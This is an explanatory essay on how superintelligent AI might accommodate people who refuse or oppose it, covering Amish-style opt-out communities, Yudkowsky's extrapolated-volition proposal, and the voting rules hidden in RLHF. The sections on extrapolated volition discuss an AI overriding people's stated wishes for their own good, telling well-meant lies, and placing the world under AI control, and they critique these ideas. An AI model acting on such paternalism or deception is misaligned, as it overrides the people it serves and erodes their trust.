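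The forum post also proposes dividing people by how much technology they want. Isolated peoples and the Amish, a Christian group known for restricting technology, already live differently from their neighbours, and people who want to keep today's way of life could become the next such group. Superintelligences would not run countries whose people had no enhancements. People with brain implants would mostly live in new cities or space colonies. AIs and uploads would get more than 99% of the territory humanity eventually occupied, because their spacecraft could accelerate harder than ones carrying human bodies. The author admits that the groups would have to mix at first, because the first person to get an implant can't live in a city of her own.

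The author expects people to find it easier to move towards more technology than away from it. Someone who grew up with the technology of 2020 might decide at 70 that she would rather go to the Moon and be young again than die of old age. A person moving the other way might have to give up her enhancements, and the low-technology group might refuse to accept her.

Some groups might also want to make certain discoveries themselves, and ask the superintelligences to withhold them. The author's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The superintelligences would not give such a group the solution or reveal whether one existed. Withholding a proof does little harm, but a community could use the same rule to withhold a cure for leukaemia. Adults can choose not to know about the cure, but it would also be kept from sick children who never agreed to the rule.

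### How the Amish decide

The Amish have practised this kind of separation for generations, mostly in the United States. About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). They belong to 3,285 congregations, usually of 20 to 40 households each.

Each Amish community decides which technologies its *Ordnung*, or code of conduct, allows. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) explains that members pray and deliberate about whether an invention would draw them closer to God and each other, then agree on a rule and keep to it. They can also accept only part of an invention. One company advertised computers for Amish customers as having "no Internet, no video, no music", according to Michigan Public (2013).

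Amish people's views on AI already differ. Harrison Dupré's *Amish Romance* reports that an Amish minister and business owner used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note. But an Amish reader who commented on Amish America's *1-800 CHATGPT* had never heard of Amish people using it.

The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* recommends that other people learn to decide together in this way. It criticizes leading AI companies for talking about what "we" should do as though "we" meant the whole human race. A few dozen families who know each other can agree on a rule and notice if it isn't working, which a country of 300 million people can't easily do. A school is also small enough to try this, so the nurse who wanted human teachers for her son's class could look for one where the other parents agreed with her.

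### Do people stay because they want to?

Amish people join the church by choosing baptism as adults, and at least 85% of Amish children eventually do so. Differences in who leaves, and from which communities, make it harder to tell whether this high rate shows that a community can restrict technology and still keep its young people happy.

MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6% of young people left the more traditional groups, while about half left the most progressive ones. This suggests that people didn't leave mainly to escape strict rules. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, explained that traditional groups tend to live in secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Leaving is a smaller step for someone from a progressive family.

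*Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) studied one settlement in Ohio. About 30% of adult children born in the late 1920s left the church, compared with 5% of those born in the 1960s. In the same period, 14–20% moved to other Amish settlements. So later generations were still willing to move, but mostly to places where life was similar.

Advanced AI could widen the gap between a community that rejects technology and the world outside it. A young person who leaves an Amish farm today has to learn to drive and use a computer. One who leaves an AI-free valley in fifty years might find that everyone outside thinks faster than she does. If hardly anyone left the valley, outsiders couldn't tell from the numbers whether people liked it there or were afraid to go. A range of communities in between would help, because someone leaving the valley could move to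 a town with chatbots before deciding about one with implants.

Families add to the pressure. In the very conservative Swartzentruber group, if a young person moves out before deciding whether to join the church, the family still sets a place for him at every meal and leaves his chair empty, according to The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return*. No central authority could or should forbid that. Someone who leaves after baptism is shunned, which means being cut off from both church and family, according to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. UniGov could pay for her to travel elsewhere, but it couldn't make her family stay in touch.

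Very few outsiders join the Amish. Research discussed in Amish America's *Study* found only 154 converts, although its data were incomplete. This fits the forum author's expectation that moving towards less technology would be harder.

### Children and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, at about 14, and learn practical work at home or with relatives. In the late 1960s, three fathers from Amish churches in Wisconsin refused to send their children to high school, although state law required attendance until 16. A court fined each of them $5. In 1972, the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

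The Court held that forcing the children to attend high school would violate their parents' religious freedom. It reasoned that high school would expose the children to values at odds with their faith just as they were preparing for adult life in the community. The state argued that children who later left the community would be badly prepared for life outside it. The Court called this speculative and found no evidence that former members became a burden on society.

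Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without asking most of the children. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. Douglas wrote that another child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut and could lose the chance. The majority replied that the parents were the ones on trial, and that the state had never claimed they were acting against their children's wishes. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case and argued that children have a "right to an open future", which adults must protect until the children can choose for themselves.

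At least some people who leave the Amish feel the lack of schooling. In Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?*, Melvin, who grew up in a Michigan settlement, says his limited schooling has put him at a disadvantage. He also misses the closeness of the community, where everyone turned up to help a family in trouble.

A child in an AI-free valley would need a list of other places to live and enough education to get by in one of them. AI could make that education easier to get than it was for Melvin, since an AI tutor might teach an 18-year-old in a year what she had missed. Her parents could then keep AI out of her childhood without taking away her chance to live elsewhere, if she knew about the tutor and could reach it.

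Medicine leaves less room for compromise, because a child who dies without treatment never grows old enough to choose. American courts already order life-saving blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, and the case for overriding a community's ban on AI-designed drugs would be much the same when a child's life depends on one.

The children of people who seek augmentation need protection too. If a boy gets a memory implant at five and his brain develops around it, he may never be able to live without it, which would stop him from joining the valley as an adult. Refusing the implant closes off less if he can still get one at 18. If implants only worked when fitted early, either choice would be permanent, and his parents couldn't keep his future fully open.

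### Who gets which land?

Whether the Sysop's offer is equal depends on how people measure a fair share. Yudkowsky thought it would be fair for the pedestrians to inherit Earth if the fraction of humanity that stayed behind was at least as large as Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough. But almost all of the mass is in the Sun. If only the planets counted, Earth would be the fair share of about 13 million people.

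Mass is also an odd way to value a planet. Earth is the only place where a pedestrian can breathe outdoors, while an upload could live anywhere with energy and computers. That is a good reason to give Earth to the pedestrians, even if few of them stay. But some people who leave may still have family graves there or want to visit.

Shares also have to last for more than one generation. Uploads could copy themselves very fast, so redividing everything equally after each birth would soon leave everyone poor. Yudkowsky suggested dividing everything only once, then requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person at least enough to live on.

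Pedestrians would face the same problem more slowly. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years. If that continued, it would reach 13 million in a century and nearly 14 billion in three. The Amish now start new settlements partly to find affordable farmland, but people confined to one valley couldn't do that. If their population grew at the same rate and their land didn't grow, each person's share after a century would be 1/32 of the original. They would have to have fewer children, buy more land or let some of their children leave.

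A poor community also has less money to pay for protection. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* explains the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that a state guarding Nozick's framework would need taxes, which might choke off communities that produced little surplus. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, calls life under Nozick's minimal state a nightmare for those who can't fend for themselves, such as the old and the sick. An AI-free town would probably earn less than its neighbours and still need to buy things from them, so a flat charge for defence could force it to adopt AI to pay the bill. The Amish are pacifists and rely on a country whose army they won't join. If AI makes the other communities very rich, they could afford to defend the town for free.

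### Opponents and the rest of the world

A separate community can give abstainers much of what they want, but opponents want the whole world to be free of advanced AI. Nozick called people who would force everyone into one pattern of life "imperialistic" utopians, and acknowledged that they would oppose his framework. The encyclopedia suggests that even they have a reason to accept it, because nobody knows for certain which way of life is best and they could learn from other people's experiments.

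That reply works only if a failed experiment doesn't destroy the other communities. When a commune runs out of food, its members can go home and others can avoid its mistakes, but nobody could do either if one town built an AI that killed everyone. An opponent who fears this isn't being imperialistic, because she is asking UniGov to treat AI the way it already treats pollution. Whether UniGov should agree depends on how likely the disaster is.

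Separate communities would do less for someone who thinks the existence of machine minds is wrong in itself. She could live in a community without them, but she would know that they existed elsewhere. Nozick held that being upset because other people live differently doesn't count as being harmed by them. If he was right, she has no claim to compensation, although she has still lost what she cared about most. In Yudkowsky's scenario, she gets no choice until the Sysop is already running.

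## Should an AI follow what people say or what they would want if better informed?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out the idea behind the bargaining scheme that Cederborg later criticised. Yudkowsky wanted humanity to decide what a superintelligence does, but he didn't want the AI to take people's requests at face value, because people often ask for things that won't get them what they want.

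In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond he wants. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his *decision*. Fred's *volition*, or extrapolated preference, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Someone who wanted to help Fred could hand him box B without explanation, tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes and let him look, or secretly move the diamond into box A. He would probably get the diamond in each case, but he would make an informed choice only if he learned where it was before choosing.

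Most questions need more than one missing fact. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who finally did. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to predict what people would want if they:

- *knew more*, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
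- *thought faster*. A man with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one if he thought for another week.
- *were more the people they wished they were*. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. His volition would leave out the killing.
- *had grown up farther together*. People form their views by dealing with each other, so the AI shouldn't model each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

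Predictions of what people would want if better informed can go wrong in several ways. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability *spread*. A student might come to want a memory implant or to dread one, depending on which of her friends gets one first. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man resents the AI for interfering when it helps him and for neglecting him when it doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

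### From one person to everyone

After predicting what individuals would want, the AI would look for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy, and it falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might counter 60% with a weak, muddled one.

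He gave no formula, but a crude one shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI multiplies each group's share of the population by the strength and the clarity of its feeling. If the 60% have a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5, they score 30. If the 10% have a strength of 5 and a clarity of 1, they score 50. The strengths have to be on a common scale, so the AI still faces Robbins's objection to comparing people's feelings, since knowing what two people would want after reflection doesn't show whose wish would be stronger.

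Preventing something requires less agreement than making it happen. The case for acting also weakens more than the case for holding back when what people would want if better informed is hard to predict (spread), contradictory (muddle) or hard to explain to them today (distance). Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on those grounds, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake they already have.

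This rule would help someone who didn't want an implant, even if the AI predicted that she would eventually be glad of one. It would help opponents of all advanced AI less, because Yudkowsky requires more agreement to avoid a wider range of futures. Banning all advanced AI would exclude a huge range, far wider than banning one dangerous kind would.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days. He decided he had confused the program that would start the process with the world people might eventually choose to live in. The starting program's job would be to work out what people would want to replace it with. If it could change only by compromise, he thought, people might never get rid of a bad rule about compromising. He took the rules on coherence and influence out of the initial design, but would allow them back in if they didn't get in the way.

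So the 10% with strong feelings have no guarantee of protection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights, but he refused to write one into the AI himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Why not start with individuals?

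An AI could avoid the tyranny of the majority by giving each person what they would want if better informed. Yudkowsky thought humanity might eventually choose this arrangement but considered it a bad starting point. Someone would have to write rules for conflicts between individual wishes, and nobody could change those rules later. A collective process could later hand control to individuals, but they couldn't restore that process if each controlled only their own share.

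The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. If humanity decided collectively, it could include chimpanzees later. Babies are a harder case because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, although his parents wish it for him. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn him into a superintelligent infant who never became recognisably human, and his parents would have no say.

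The argument about babies is strong, but the argument about who can reverse a mistake is weaker than it looks. If a majority disenfranchised a minority, the minority couldn't reverse that either. Yudkowsky expected that people might adopt a bill of rights that bound their descendants forever. Abstainers could therefore be unable to reverse the majority's mistakes under one scheme or the programmers' mistakes under the other. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to propose a design that allows coercion.

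### The off switch

If people's extrapolated wish was for no AI to carry out such wishes, the system would replace itself with something they preferred or shut itself down. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, it would call a programmer or stop. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a *Last Judge*, one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could never steer the AI, but they could turn it off until they set it irrevocably in motion.

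This provision gives opponents a chance that most plans for superintelligence don't. If humanity would reject such an AI after reflection, the AI would shut down. But that wouldn't stop another group from building one without this provision, and opponents who remained a minority after reflection would still lose.

### Three reasons to refuse

What someone who refuses AI would want if better informed depends on why they refuse. Suppose Walter won't use a medical AI because he believes it reports his questions to his insurer. It doesn't, and if he knew that, he would use it every week. Only one false belief separates what he says he wants from what he would want if better informed. That still doesn't entitle the AI to start treating him, because his doctor can tell him the truth and let him decide.

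Helen, the bookkeeper, would refuse AI whatever she learned about it, so nobody can claim that she secretly wants a chatbot. If she asks only for control over her own life, few other people have much reason to oppose her. But she and Walter look alike from the outside. If only the AI can predict what each of them would want if better informed, Helen has to rely on the system she rejects to confirm that she would still reject it.

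Nadia objects to any machine building a model of her mind. To find out whether she would still object after reflection, the AI would have to build one. Yudkowsky considered that people in general might not want a machine "without an immortal soul" to predict them, and he expected the attempt to fail early and harmlessly in that case. It wouldn't be harmless for Nadia, because the AI would already have modeled her mind by the time it learned that she still objected.

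Leaving Nadia out would deny her any influence over decisions that affect her. The AI might do better with a coarser method, estimating from ordinary surveys how many people share her view and treating her stated refusal as final on matters that affect only her own life. Yudkowsky thought an AI might predict some wishes of a whole population more reliably than one person's, perhaps from very rough models.

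Rough models would also be less likely to be conscious. A detailed enough simulation of Nadia might be conscious, in which case making and deleting it could wrong two people. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid such simulations, but he worried that avoiding them might bias the results, especially about which simulations count as conscious.

### For their own good

Suppose Walter's doctor shows him exactly where his data goes, and he still refuses the medical AI. Yudkowsky thought a human helper should stop there, because people are bad at predicting each other and have evolved a strong tendency to interfere with others "for their own good". If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician who overrules them shouldn't claim to be carrying out their will.

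But Yudkowsky thought an AI might need different rules. He saw little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie granting Fred's wish after warning him that it was dangerous. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a discussion of what an idealised version of a person would advise, he describes someone about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of her decisions would predict that she drinks it, even though she wants water.

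The bleach case is an emergency, but in most other cases there is time to talk. If a person would agree as soon as she heard the facts, the AI can tell her the facts, or ask a human to do so if she is an abstainer. If she would agree only after years of education, no one, including her, can easily check whether the AI is right about what she would think. Acting on extrapolated preferences is therefore safest when the AI could instead inform the person and ask what she wants.

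The economist Robin Hanson objected to the whole plan in a comment on Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He wrote that many people would see an attempt to put the world under an AI's control as "an act of war against them", however well-meaning the AI's goal was. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to divide a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie.

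In the post, he said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He hoped a superintelligence would set up better background rules for the world and then fade from view. But he refused to program this hope into the AI, because that would impose his own philosophy on everyone else.

His restraint is consistent, but people who fear an interfering AI have only his guess that humanity would choose a quiet one to rely on. The pie comparison also suits users better than opponents, who would rather the AI not be built at all.

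Programmers could reduce the danger by setting limits that no extrapolated wish can override. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, proposes honesty as one of these limits. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's plan might conclude that a wiser humanity would approve of some well-meant lies, and so tell those lies. A strict rule of honesty would prevent that. It would also stop the AI from pretending to be a human nurse to get Walter to use the medical service.

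### What if people never agree?

Extrapolating even one person's wishes may not give a single answer. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticised the idea that anyone could survey all her possible lives from a single, fully informed point of view. She also argued, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. A version of Helen who had spent a century with AI might share so few of her concerns that Helen would have no reason to take its advice.

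The order in which people experience things could also affect what they would want if better informed. An AI might try to predict what a 20-year-old who can't decide about memory implants would want after a year among friends who have them and a year in an AI-free valley. She would end up with the same information whichever year came first, but starting with her friends might leave her bored by the valley, while starting in the valley might leave her frightened of implants.

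The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem about comparing two lives. A person may need to have lived both to judge them properly, but living one first changes how the other seems. Yudkowsky replies that the AI could use the person's current values to compare descriptions of the two lives, without simulating her living either. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. For the same reason, the 20-year-old's delight after getting an implant wouldn't show that she should get one.

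That reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because the order in which she hears arguments could change the values she uses to judge the lives. Yudkowsky would have the AI follow many possible paths and treat the answer as uncertain if they led to different answers. The programmers' choices might also matter, since he accepted that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation could produce different results. He would let them try about three definitions. If they went beyond that, he thought, they would be incompetent, and searching for an answer they liked would be gerrymandering.

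Yudkowsky had some reasons for optimism. Better information would remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. He also thought that goodwill like Gandhi's, which extended to everyone, adds up across a population, while hatreds tend to cancel out because hostile peoples want opposite things. However, the belief that humans shouldn't share the world with cleverer minds needn't involve hatred or a factual mistake, so it might well survive. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner of its own approach, doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

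Yudkowsky says the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere. In a later account, he gives the example that nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a rogue AI, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent that outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone. If people's wishes didn't cohere on anything, he would conclude that the programmers had chosen a bad definition.

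This works well for deciding how involved AI should be in people's lives, because people can make different choices about that, as they can about pizza. But it works badly for deciding whether an advanced AI should exist. If well-informed people remained split, an AI that took no action would continue to exist, while shutting itself down would give its opponents what they wanted. The outcome would therefore depend on the default, as it depends on the baseline in bargaining.

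By 2023, Yudkowsky advised against making this the goal of the first very advanced AI because it is so hard to get right. He thought the first AI should have a limited task, and that people could agree in advance to try the larger project afterwards. Even accurate extrapolation wouldn't remove Cederborg's worry that a few hostile people could exploit the method of combining everyone's wishes.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

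People can also agree on what to do only because they disagree about what will happen. Suppose Ann and Ben are now deciding whether their country should build an advanced AI. The AI could turn out to be either weak, and so a useful tool that changes little, or strong enough to transform society. Ann would like a weak AI and dread a strong one, while Ben would like a strong AI and consider a weak one a ruinous waste. Each expects to get the kind they want, so both favor building it. Assume also that their utilities are on the same scale.

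| | Ann | Ben | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of no AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of weak AI | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Utility of strong AI | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Believed chance that the AI is weak | 90% | 10% | |
| Expected utility of building | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from building, and Ben expects the same with the probabilities reversed. Both want to build, so the Pareto principle favours building. But whichever AI they get, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2, so the total is −1 whatever probabilities they might agree on.

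If Ann and Ben agreed on the odds, they would never both want to build. Ann would want to build only if the chance of a weak AI was above two-thirds, and Ben only if it was below one-third. If the chance was between one-third and two-thirds, both would oppose building.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement should carry no weight when people agree for conflicting reasons. In his example, an international body has offered to pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour, and everyone in the poor country wants it. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. Mongin thinks the body shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build, but he doesn't conclude that it should refuse, since the conflicting reasons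 don't support that either.

An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, credits him with the phrase "spurious unanimity", which also fits the two duellists who each expected to win.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. He had also helped to prove that, under fairly general conditions, a decision-maker that follows the same theory as everyone else and respects every unanimous preference must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With a stronger form of the Pareto principle, no such decision-maker is possible.

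Mongin thought it would not be enough to respect unanimity only when people also agree about the facts. In his example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each will assume that the other drew a black ball, so someone who drew a white ball will say odd and someone who drew a black one will say even. If both say odd, the observer should conclude that both drew white balls and the total is even.

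Two engineers at rival AI companies could be in the same position. Each might see a rare warning sign but call the technology safe, because one sign alone is probably a fluke. An AI that combined only their conclusions would also call it safe, even though two signs might reveal a serious flaw. The AI should combine their evidence instead, or the engineers should talk to each other. Yudkowsky's condition that people "knew more" would have a similar effect, and it would end Ann and Ben's agreement too. But everyone would then have to trust the AI's estimate of the odds.

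### Serving people who disagree about the facts

If people won't accept a common estimate, an AI might have to serve them despite their differing beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how it should do that. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate his answer with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

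If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet. A robot that gave their utilities fixed weights and decided after seeing the cake couldn't carry out the plan, because the colour changes neither person's utility.

Critch proved that an AI's plan for two people must meet two conditions to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other. The AI must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply the weight it gives each person by the probability that person assigned to what the AI has since observed, which shifts influence towards whoever predicted better.

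To see why, imagine that the AI tosses a weighted coin and doesn't look at the result. Heads means the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, while tails means the same for Bob. The best plan for this gamble also maximises a weighted sum of the utility Alice and Bob each expect. As evidence arrives, the AI grows more confident about how the coin landed, and so gives more weight to the person whose beliefs fit the evidence better. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the evidence would favour neither of them and their weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

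Opponents and users of AI could make a similar bargain. Suppose they start with equal weight in decisions about AI, and the opponents think a serious accident within ten years is 80% likely while the users think it is 10% likely. An accident in that time would shift the weights to 8 to 1 in the opponents' favour, and ten years without one would shift them to 9 to 2 in the users' favour. Each side expects to gain weight, so both may prefer this to a fixed compromise. Critch hoped that such arrangements would make sharing an AI more attractive to rival nations than racing to build their own.

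But the cake bet is itself a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40. The method also gives less influence to people who predict badly how AI will develop, although they have as much at stake as those who predict well.

Critch acknowledged other limits. His proof assumes that the people know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them, and in practice they might lie about what they believe. Pareto optimality also permits an AI that serves Alice and ignores Bob, so somebody still has to choose fair starting weights. Winning a bet can also be worthless, since an opponent of AI who expects it to kill everyone would gain nothing from more influence after she was proved right.

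## How do today's AI systems combine conflicting views?

Critch's method requires information about what each person believes and how much they want each outcome. Developers of today's chatbots collect far less, mostly records of which of two answers somebody preferred. RLHF uses these choices to shape a single model's behaviour, and all the leading labs use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

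It has four steps:

1. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers.
3. The developer trains the reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict their picks.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved after step 1.

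Step 3 usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*):

P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*)))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point more than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points more wins 88%.

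This is a sensible way to treat raters who are all looking for the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, for example when they judge which of two translations is more accurate. But raters can disagree about whether a child should confide in a chatbot without anyone having made a mistake. The reward model still has to give each answer one score, so training it settles their disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this as an implicit voting rule, which designers may adopt without meaning to.

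### A hidden Borda count

Halpern and colleagues, who compare this rule to a Borda count, give the exact result for an idealised case, in which the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. An answer's Borda score is then the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over the rivals it might face:

Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of P(*y* beats *z*)

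The theorem is that the reward model ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

Training adjusts an answer's reward until its predicted win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. If the prediction is too low, raising the reward improves the fit, and if it is too high, lowering the reward does. Because every answer faces the same pool of rivals and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa.

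Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether his ten-year-old should have an AI tutor, and 100 raters rank three possible answers. Fifty-one put "yes" first, "it depends" second and "no" last. The other 49 put "it depends" first, "no" second and "yes" last.

| Answer | Share preferring it to "yes" | To "it depends" | To "no" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| It depends | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
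| No | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those a narrow majority likes best, so "it depends" can get the highest reward even though a majority prefers "yes". This can spare a minority from an answer it can't stand, but critics complain that it also rewards bland answers.

The middle answer doesn't always win. If the 49 raters had ranked "no" first and "yes" last, "yes" would have averaged 51%, "it depends" 50% and "no" 49%. The reward model would then give its highest score to "yes", the answer those 49 raters liked least.

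Seemingly minor technical choices can also reverse the result. Many developers ask several raters about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's pick. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. In the table, "yes" wins both of its votes, so it would rank above "it depends".

Step 4 can make a chatbot always give an answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer. Suppose there are only two answers, the raters split 51 to 49, and the chatbot starts out giving each answer half the time. The reward gap is 0.04 points. With a strong penalty for straying from its starting behavior, the trained chatbot might give the more popular answer 51% of the time. If the penalty were 100 times weaker, it would give that answer 98% of the time, and with no penalty it would do so every time.

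Unlike the idealised reward model, a real one can't score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters to score every answer. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, considers reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The weights that best fit all the comparisons together may get some pairs wrong, including a pair on which every rater agrees. Standard training can therefore violate the Pareto principle, which every common voting method respects. Micha describes another rule that never violates it, so the failure comes from the training method and not from the raters' disagreements.

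### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect tally of comparisons doesn't directly record how much anyone cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much harm this can do. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best average utility any policy could have given people, divided by the average utility they actually get. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had.

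It helps if raters are a little inconsistent. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 0.1 to them, and 49 strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 1 to them. Each group gets nothing from the other answer. B's average value is 0.49, compared with 0.051 for A. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 51 to 49, and the distortion (the ratio of B's average value to A's) is nearly 10.

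But people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number, β, sets how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. If β is 5, each of the 51 people who slightly prefer A picks it only 62% of the time, while the 49 who strongly prefer B nearly always pick it. B then wins about 68% of the comparisons, so the result reflects how strongly people feel as well as which answer they prefer.

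Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below a limit of about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. For very consistent raters (large β), the limit is about β/2, and RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice that limit. When the penalty for straying from the original model limits what the chatbot can learn, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β.

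These figures describe the least favourable possible population, so they don't show that real chatbots serve people this badly. Haghtalab also co-wrote a partial defence of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the chatbot tends to give before step 4. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking raters to compare the chatbot's own answers, instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

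Collecting more information from each rater would also help. With one comparison per person, a population that barely cares looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per person were enough, under certain conditions, to tell such populations apart. A developer could then aim for something other than the highest average utility, such as the largest product of people's utilities. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how much she cares.

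### Training a chatbot that no rival can beat

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game between two versions of a chatbot, instead of giving each answer a single score. Each version is trained to give answers that raters prefer to the other's. The goal is a version that no rival can beat more than half the time.

This approach can cope with cycles, like the one among the 100 voters. A chatbot that always recommended the same policy to them would lose to a rival that recommended one of the others. The unbeatable strategy is to recommend no AI 36% of the time, limited AI 30% and full involvement 34%. Against a rival that always recommends full involvement, for example, it wins half the time.

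Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible worst-case distortion, whatever the penalty for straying from the original model. But it mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. If 51 raters prefer one answer and 49 prefer another, Nash learning without a penalty always gives the first answer, as RLHF does.

### Different answers for different people

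In 2023, Abhilash Mishra used the impossibility theorems of Arrow and Sen to argue that no voting rule could democratically align one AI with everybody through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mishra concluded that developers should disclose their voting rule and build systems for particular groups of users rather than everyone.

That second recommendation suggests a way around the theorems, which are about groups that need one collective ranking. A chatbot that can identify who is asking doesn't need one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each user gets a utility of 1 from the answer their type likes and 0 from the other. The average utility is 0.5 if everyone gets the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, but 1 if the chatbot can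 identify each user's type and answer accordingly.

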